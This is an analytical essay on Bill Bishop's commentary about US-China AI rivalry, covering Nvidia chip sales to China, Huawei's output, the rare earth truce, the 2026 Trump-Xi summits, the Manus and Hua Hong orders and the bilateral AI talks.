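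DeepSeek's experience supports him on training. Its researchers found that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, performed only 60% as well as an H100. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's hardware, it reportedly ran into unstable performance, slow links between chips and weak software, according to the *China Bulletin* (2026) of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

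Beijing's later policy also came close to what Bishop described. In July The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Arcesati calls this a "mix-and-match strategy" in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, written for the German research institute MERICS. Chinese companies use foreign chips for the most demanding work while Huawei and other domestic makers catch up and gain market share.

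The distinction weakens Bishop's August 2025 claim that the H20 would help China make up for Huawei's limited supply. If China could already make inference chips good enough to turn the H20 down, the H20 would have helped it less than he suggested. He could answer that China still had too few of these chips, since its companies later placed a large order with Nvidia that they would be unlikely to place if they had all the inference chips they needed. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, with a combined list price above $35 billion.

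Bishop's May 2025 judgement that China was "probably a lost cause" for Nvidia needs only a modest revision, since he had allowed for near-term sales even then. In February he added that the leadership also wanted one of Nvidia's chips, for a while and in rationed amounts. He had not given up the longer-term forecast. In Bishop (2026), *April Politburo meeting; Manus mess; Hostile foreign forces encouraging "lying flat"*, he reprinted the passage from Xi's 2025 study session that he had called bad news for Nvidia.

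The H200 was also a better test of Beijing's resolve than the H20. China could not match the chip's power, companies were short of computing power, and street prices had tripled, yet officials still kept most of the supply out. The Council on Foreign Relations had argued in December that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get a better chip. That explanation looks weaker now that Beijing has turned away most of the H200 supply too, unless it was holding out for Blackwell. Still, if Nvidia can deliver $35 billion of graphics cards, it has not yet lost China as a source of revenue.

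### The strengths Bishop named

In the February interview, Bishop also described Chinese strengths that have little to do with chips. He said the Chinese drone maker DJI beats its American rivals on performance and price, and that police departments need its products. He therefore thought American drone companies had celebrated new US restrictions on DJI too early. The government had already loosened those restrictions to allow older models and parts. "China has a supply chain for this stuff, and we still don't," he said. One of the hosts, who had looked into small drone motors, knew of only one American maker, and its private equity owners had moved production abroad. The supply chain matters for AI partly because robots need small motors too.

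Bishop said that energy was "not an issue for China", which could build as many data centres as it liked if it could get the chips. China added about 950 gigawatts of solar capacity in five years, including 315 in 2025, as Jeremy Wallace of Johns Hopkins University notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). But the shortage of chips is a serious constraint. In the same collection, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium, a consultancy, describes local governments that raced to build data centres with little regard for demand. Only about 28% of Chinese organisations use the cloud, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. Many run their own small facilities instead, which spreads scarce AI chips thinly.

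Bishop said that Chinese companies could get around the shortage at home by renting as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted in data centres abroad, and that the controls were therefore not "clean". He gave no figures, and he probably overstated how many chips they could rent. The Council on Foreign Relations found no evidence of any large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, but that does not rule out renting. The November 2026 rules may have changed the situation since he spoke.

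### Diffusion and the race for advanced AI

Bishop gave most weight to the AI+ initiative, China's programme for getting AI into industry, public services and daily life. He thought Beijing was more interested in putting useful AI into things people already have, such as the messaging app WeChat or medical advice services, than in huge models and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. He called this approach "pragmatic". The State Council's August 2025 plan aimed for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. When the Politburo called for officials to "fully implement" AI+ in April 2026, Bishop pointed out the phrase to his readers.

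The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, confirms much of this. AI appears 52 times in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan, according to Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute. The new plan also includes an AI+ programme and a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That was the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, though "explore" suggests caution. Paul Triolo, another DigiChina contributor, noted a similar line about exploring very large computing clusters. Bishop was right about where the emphasis lay, but that does not mean Beijing had left advanced AI to the Americans.

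The drafters went further on self-reliance than before, authorising "extraordinary measures" and demanding "decisive breakthroughs" in chips and basic software. Trivium China doubted that money and political will could speed up chip development much.

Bishop acknowledged that Chinese models might not be at the level of ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. He called the sums Chinese AI companies were raising on the stock market, with some exaggeration, "a rounding error" next to OpenAI's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centres as their Chinese competitors. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the strongest American ones.

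Bishop expected DeepSeek's next model, V4, around the Lunar New Year on 17 February, but on 2 April the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission was still describing its release as imminent. Accounts of which chips DeepSeek had used to train it also conflicted. Bishop cited a report by The Information that DeepSeek was using Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it was not supposed to have. Nvidia had dismissed an earlier report of smuggled Blackwells, saying it had seen no substantiation. The commission wrote that DeepSeek had purportedly relied on chips from Huawei and another Chinese maker, Cambricon. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can train a model on one maker's chips and adapt it to run on another's. DeepSeek had a reason to stress the Chinese chips, because officials had pressed it hard to use them. The commission also relayed reports that V4 had beaten GPT-4o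 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in DeepSeek's own coding tests, but both American models dated from 2024.

### The case that China is overrated

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and security at the White House under Biden, worries that Americans overrate Chinese chips. He told ChinaTalk that letting American companies sell China chips slightly better than its own best gives them a "perverse" incentive to exaggerate what China can make. Huang had recently said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking.

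The US government estimated Huawei's 2025 output at 200,000 AI chips, and other estimates ran as high as 400,000, while Nvidia expected to make four to five million. The best American chips were also about five times as powerful. In the fuller version of his case, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argued that Huawei would produce only about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025 and 2% in 2027, even if it made twice as many chips as the highest public estimates. According to Huawei's published schedule, its 2026 chips would be less powerful than the one it was already selling, probably because controls on chipmaking equipment leave Chinese factories stuck with an older process.

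These forecasts vary. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's best chip would be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's in 2027, but the Council on Foreign Relations' figure a few months later was 17. He also compares one Chinese company with a supplier to the whole world, although he replied to that objection by saying that well over half of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. Even allowing for these objections, the gap is large. Its effect on AI is less certain, because Chinese models trail by months, while a country with a twentieth of its rival's chip output might be expected to trail by years. Foreign data centres and older stocks of Nvidia chips explain part of the difference. So does distillation, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese labs of using on a large scale.

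McGuire and Bishop disagree less than the word "overrated" suggests. McGuire accepts that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, applications and electricity, and Bishop agrees that China cannot make the training chips it needs. Both oppose selling it advanced chips, for compatible reasons. Bishop thinks Huang underrates Xi's determination when he argues for selling. Trump's officials thought the sales would do little harm because Huawei had nearly caught up, but McGuire thinks they overrated Huawei. McGuire had warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, but that didn't happen, mainly because Beijing let in so few.

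Arcesati has doubts about AI+, in which Bishop saw China's pragmatism. She reads the 70% and 90% targets as signals of where officials and companies should put their effort, since nobody can say exactly what 90% penetration would mean. Local governments are short of cash, many Chinese AI companies struggle to make a profit, and state-owned enterprises may be slow to reorganise their work around the technology. She suggests judging the programme by output per worker in each industry instead of the number of robots installed. Automation could also eliminate jobs in a country where many young people cannot find work. Bishop told TBPN that the government could press companies not to lay people off, though he didn't think it had a good solution to youth unemployment. Such pressure might protect jobs, but it would also reduce the productivity gains Arcesati wants to measure.

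### The Hua Hong order

In late April 2026 Reuters reported that Washington had ordered several equipment makers to halt some shipments to Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. With the H200 already approved, American policy now looked rather like Thompson's February 2025 proposal to sell finished chips but tighten limits on the machines for making them. Bishop was not sure the order would achieve much, because equipment companies might keep supplying Hua Hong through foreign subsidiaries if it did not cover them. He also thought it risky so soon before a Trump–Xi summit, since Chinese officials might see it as breaking the understanding the two men had reached in South Korea the previous October. He asked whether the reason for the order might be that Trump's team was now more worried about China's progress towards its own "good enough AI chips".

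## October 2025 to December 2026: whether calmer relations favour Beijing

Bishop thought the Hua Hong order might break the one-year trade truce that Trump and Xi agreed in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. China's strongest leverage in those negotiations was its hold over the supply of rare earths, a group of 17 metals. Manufacturers need them for the strong magnets in electric motors and missiles, and China refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply.

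### The Busan truce

Beijing began requiring export licences for several rare earths in April 2025, in reply to Trump's tariffs, and within two months some carmakers abroad had halted production lines. On 29 September Washington extended its trade blacklist to any firm at least half-owned by a company already on it, which threatened to cut thousands more Chinese businesses off from American technology. Ten days later Beijing announced much wider controls. Goods made outside China would need a Chinese licence if they contained even small amounts of its rare earths, and officials would examine applications involving advanced chips one by one. Trump then threatened an extra 100% tariff.

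At Busan, the United States paused the blacklist extension and cancelled most of the threatened tariff increases, according to Sankey (2025) in *US-China Deal Leaves the Big Questions Unanswered*. China reportedly paused its rare earth restrictions and resumed buying American soybeans.

The blacklist was the part that mattered for AI. American officials had usually presented export controls as security measures that were not negotiable in trade talks. Now they had traded one away, at least for a year, and *President Trump and President Xi*, a briefing by the consultancy APCO, concluded that such controls had become "deal-able". Chip controls slow Chinese companies gradually, but a shortage of magnets can stop an American factory within weeks, and new mines and refineries take years to build. Any official proposing a new control therefore had to consider what Beijing might withhold in return.

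Even with this leverage, China did not get Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Nvidia had been pressing Trump to allow the sales, but his own officials stopped them. Bishop (2025) put this news in the headline of his 3 November issue, *Xi at APEC; US-China deal; Rare earths; Nvidia thwarted by Trump officials*. He also pointed out that the White House fact sheet on the deal differed from the Chinese statement.

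Two days later he and Sharp discussed why Beijing was probably "happy with a tactical retreat and the new status quo", according to the notes to *The US-China Deal One Week Later*. They expected stability to last at least through April, which it did. The notes also mention "clarity about American pain points", and Beijing kept the means to press on them. A week later, *US-China Follow-Through; New Xi Textbooks and a New Aircraft Carrier* covered a report that China would set up a system of approved American buyers for rare earths, so officials would still decide who got them. On 10 December, when the H200 decision came up on the podcast, Bishop published an episode with "U.S. Concessions Piling Up Amid a Push for 'Stability'" in its title.

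### The Manus order

Manus is an AI company that Chinese engineers founded and later moved to Singapore. It makes agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Meta bought it in December 2025, and by late April 2026 Beijing had ordered the two companies to undo the deal.

Bishop had some sympathy for the order. He quoted a Reuters report that Meta had spent only a few weeks checking the company, and that neither firm had asked Chinese regulators to approve the sale or the move to Singapore. Bishop found this "remarkable" and thought it made the decision "more justifiable". He thought the government might also use it as a pretext to pursue the investors, lawyers and accountants, since they should all have known the rules. He suspected Meta had overpaid for a company with little technology of its own and might be glad of a second chance. Even so, he thought the order sent "a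 chilling message to PRC entrepreneurs and investors".

The order extends self-reliance from chips to companies and the people who run them, because a founder who moves abroad may still need Beijing's permission to sell. But investors will pay less for a Chinese start-up that no foreigner can buy, and ambitious founders have a reason to leave earlier. Beijing seems to have anticipated these departures. Nikkei Asia reported in an August headline, collected by the Hoover Institution (2026), that China had tightened border crossings after the Manus deal.

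In his issue of 28 April, a little over two weeks before the two leaders met, Bishop covered the Manus and Hua Hong orders, through which each government was restricting the other's access to technology. He called whatever stability the relationship had "very tenuous".

### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump arrived in Beijing on 13 May. Xi told him the next day that the two had agreed to build a "constructive China-US relationship of strategic stability", which would guide relations for three years and beyond. Xi defined it as cooperation first, "moderate" competition, "manageable" differences and the promise of peace.

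Bishop reads party phrases closely, and for him this wording was the main event of the visit. In Sinocism's *Trump meets Xi; The new vision of building a constructive China-U.S. relationship*, he wrote that Chinese leaders wanted a period of détente and might now get one "on terms favorable to them for the rest of Trump's second term". The wording accepted that the countries compete, as Xi had already done with Biden in 2023. But if competition had to be moderate, Beijing might get to define "moderate" and then describe tighter technology controls, or new measures against Chinese industrial overcapacity, as violations of something Trump had personally agreed to.

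Bishop also asked whether the Americans had agreed to the phrase, since the White House's first account of the meeting left it out. The fact sheet it issued that Sunday included the phrase but added "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". Bishop (2026), in *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability; Taiwan; Putin to Beijing*, called this "a big win for Xi Jinping and the PRC". He traced the formula to the "new type" of great-power relationship that Xi had proposed to President Obama in 2013. Earlier administrations had resisted frameworks that China defined, so he considered American acceptance of this one "very significant" even with the added condition. *Trump-Xi Beijing summit raises the question* (2026), published by OMFIF, a think tank on central banking and economic policy, also traced the formula to Xi's earlier proposal and concluded that it favoured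 China.

Bishop thought Beijing understood that the arrangement was not friendship. On the day Trump landed, a think tank under China's Ministry of State Security declared in a report, which Bishop translated in full, that the two countries had entered "a new phase of strategic stalemate". He also quoted the writer Li Haokai, who saw in the work of leading Chinese scholars "a calculated stalling tactic" by both sides. Bishop thought the new phase might be stabilising but was also tenuous, since the White House did not see much fairness or reciprocity in the relationship either.

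If both sides are stalling, the outcome depends on how each uses the time. Bishop believed Trump's team understood that China would use it to "derisk and reduce reliance on the US", as the new Five-Year Plan had laid out. But he was not sure Washington had "the political will or capacity" to do the same, particularly as Beijing would use every means it had to obstruct American derisking.

This is his most explicit case against complacency, although he did not use the word. He accused Huang of misjudging what Xi wanted, but here he assumed that American officials had judged Xi correctly and might still fail to act. Better intelligence about China would not solve that problem. Washington would have to pay for mines, refineries and factories for many years, even while China threatened to cut off supplies or offered deals to the companies that lobby against the effort.

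Bishop also links AI to other issues between the two countries. The supply of Chinese magnets affects how far Washington can tighten chip controls, and most advanced chips still come from Taiwan. In a Fox News interview that Friday, Trump said he wanted Taiwan's chipmakers to move to America and called a $12 billion arms package for the island "a very good negotiating chip". Bishop noted that official policy had not changed but that the comments had caused "a lot of consternation", and asked whether Trump would get anything from Xi if he cancelled the weapons.

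### Who has made better use of the calm?

CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) likewise judged that Xi wanted more time and strategic space, and hoped to prevent new tariffs and export controls. ChinaTalk's *Prestige on the Cheap* asked which country was using the pause better, and contrasted China's steady work on domestic chips with America's struggle over rare earths.

The best evidence that time has helped China comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society who worked in China for most of the past two decades. In Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he described the shortage of computing power as "a managed condition rather than a crisis". Chinese laboratories still wanted more high-end chips, but they had reorganised around the shortage. One drawback was the engineering time needed to adapt models to domestic hardware.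 Elsewhere he cited a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, which a Chinese food delivery company had trained entirely on a cluster of 50,000 Huawei chips. If a delivery company could now do what DeepSeek had reportedly failed to do, Bishop's February remark that China "can't make the chips they need for training" was going out of date within months.

Washington has also acted. The readings for the November 2025 podcast included a *Wall Street Journal* report that start-ups making rare earth magnets had sealed a $1.4 billion deal with the Trump administration. The deal is a sign of political will, but it will be some time before anyone can judge the resulting production capacity.

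A stronger point against Bishop is that the calm did not stop Washington from adding controls. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the United States tightened its restrictions on AI chips just before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The two leaders still agreed to maintain the trade truce, which was due to expire in January, although Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) had warned in May that further competitive measures risked another escalation. But Bishop had predicted that Beijing could object to new controls, not that it would end the truce over them. Beijing did use the formula when objecting to other American conduct. In July the foreign minister, Wang Yi, complained to Secretary of State Marco Rubio of "negative words and deeds" by the United States and told him to keep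 to "the track set by the two heads of state".

Some scholars think calmer relations are worth having, whichever side makes better use of them. Shambaugh (2026), in *Parsing the Results of the Xi-Trump Summit*, called the stabilisation "badly needed" and saw considerable value in direct exchanges even where they produced few agreements. Drezner (2026), in *Was There A Trump-Xi Summit?*, quoted the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss, who hoped that stalemate could become a "durable détente" and thought a "cold peace" might be the only realistic aim. Scholars who take this view can accept that China is derisking faster, because they are more concerned with the danger of war. Even slightly reducing the chance of a war over Taiwan could be worth more than a year's lead in magnets. Bishop did not propose ending the truce, but he wanted to know what Washington would do with it.

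### Kimi K3 and the quarrel over open models

Two months after the Beijing summit, China presented its own plan for AI to other countries. Representatives of 29 countries signed an agreement with Wang Yi to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. On the eve of Shanghai's annual AI conference, a state television account published an article arguing that closed models and restricted computing power kept other countries dependent, and that China wanted to explore "another order" based on open-source AI. Bishop (2026) translated the article in *WAIC; Another order for AI; Kimi's new model*. The Chinese company Moonshot released a powerful open model, Kimi K3, the same day the article appeared, and Bishop assumed it had coordinated the timing with the authorities. He wrote that K3 "could change lots of assumptions" if it was as good as the first reviews suggested.

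Within a week American officials were threatening sanctions. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling a model from the American company Anthropic on a large scale, and of using servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand. If he was right about Thailand, the case supports Bishop's claim in February that Chinese companies were getting round the controls by using data centres abroad. Bishop (2026), in *Wang Huning tours Tibet; US government officials go after Moonshot*, did not simply accept the charge. He said Moonshot should publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) and explain what hardware it had used. He saw a high chance of American action if officials were telling Trump that Chinese laboratories were ripping America off and might crash the stock market, and he expected Sacks and Huang to come to Washington to argue the other side.

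China was also less committed to openness than the state television article implied. That month, Quartz (2026) reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while Washington was considering whether to restrict American companies' use of Chinese models.

### The AI talks

The two governments had agreed in May to open an official dialogue on AI. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* described this as the end of a two-year freeze. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the governments would set up a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", such as terrorists and criminal hackers. Bishop said of Bessent's remarks that "lots of things are not yet locked down".

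*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the first session took place around Xi's visit to Washington in September, although Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. Xi used the visit to urge safeguards on AI, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The governments then announced a channel for handling AI incidents and faster work on military crisis communications, but CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs. In Shenzhen the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails". Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military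 AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how this would work.

Talks of this kind have failed before. The Biden administration brought technical experts to Geneva in May 2024 to discuss extreme risks, but the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. In a Brookings commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) concluded from this that each delegation should combine senior officials with technical experts. They would limit the agenda to exchanging good practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating commitments or discussing export controls. The Carnegie Endowment also favoured talks but said Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax its controls in return for Chinese promises.

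Bishop's analysis of the summit does not rule out such talks. Any conflict is over whether they can be kept separate from the dispute over chips. An American delegation can refuse to discuss chips, but the formula that Trump accepted lets Beijing raise them everywhere else as part of the overall relationship. Beijing has good reason to do so, since Graylin found after his July visit that export controls and blacklists had replaced tariffs as China's main grievance.

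Chris McGuire, the former White House official who thinks Americans overrate Chinese chips, is part of a debate at the Council on Foreign Relations about whether the two countries could reach something like arms control for AI. His colleague Sebastian Mallaby described the debate on the Council's *Trump-Xi + Mutually Assured Disruption + Boeing, Beef, and Beans*. McGuire's estimates of the chip gap strengthen the case for keeping chip controls out of any bargain. If America's advantage in computing power is as large as he believes, a chips-for-safety deal would trade something measurable for promises that are hard to verify. Narrow talks and firm controls would fit both his position and Bishop's.

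China may have its own reasons to talk about AI safety. In July Xi told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". In *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), Trivium China interpreted this as a shift from warning that AI might go wrong to saying that it was going wrong. This was stronger language than Xi used at the April 2025 study session, when Bishop concentrated on chips. A government can want both protection from rogue AI and relief from export controls, so Beijing's interest in relief does not prove that its concern about safety is fake.

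### Graylin's case against the race

Graylin makes the most fundamental objection to American policy. On a Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he rejected the idea that the first country to build AGI will dominate the other. He said the United States was spending over a trillion dollars a year on AI and China $50 billion to $80 billion, yet Chinese models scored within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks. Most Chinese companies, he said, were trying to get good-enough AI into industry, and only one or two laboratories shared Silicon Valley's fixation on AGI. He called it "complete BS" that America could not slow down because China would not, arguing that China already regulates AI more heavily than Europe does and checks models before release.

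The benchmark figure somewhat overstates China's position, because a small difference in scores can hide a larger one in difficult work, and distillation may account for part of the progress. But Bishop's argument does not depend on a race to AGI. He too had said that Beijing cared more about useful products than about AGI. He is concerned with which country can cut off the other's supplies, and the United States would still need magnets if it stopped racing.

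They agree about the H200 as well. Graylin said Beijing turned the chip down because an independent Chinese industry was worth more to it than reaching a benchmark a few months sooner. This describes the government's priorities better than those of Chinese companies, which were still eager for foreign chips. The two men differ over the value of export controls. Graylin recalled that after earlier American sanctions, officials called his friends in the Chinese chip industry the next day, offering money and help in finding customers. Rules then required data centres to buy some of their chips domestically. "Every fence that we've erected, taught them how to climb better," he said. His account supports Huang's complaint about the controls, but his explanation of the H200 refusal gives less support to Huang's remedy.

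Graylin proposes that the two countries set up hotlines, so that neither mistakes a terrorist's cyberattack for the other's, and warn each other of weaknesses in banks and power grids. He also wants makers of machines that synthesise genetic material, most of which he said come from America or China, to block known dangerous sequences. Bishop's doubts apply more to the warnings than to the blocking of sequences. A warning about a weakness in a power grid also tells a rival where to attack if the owner is slow to repair it, whereas blocking a dangerous sequence gives neither country leverage over the other.
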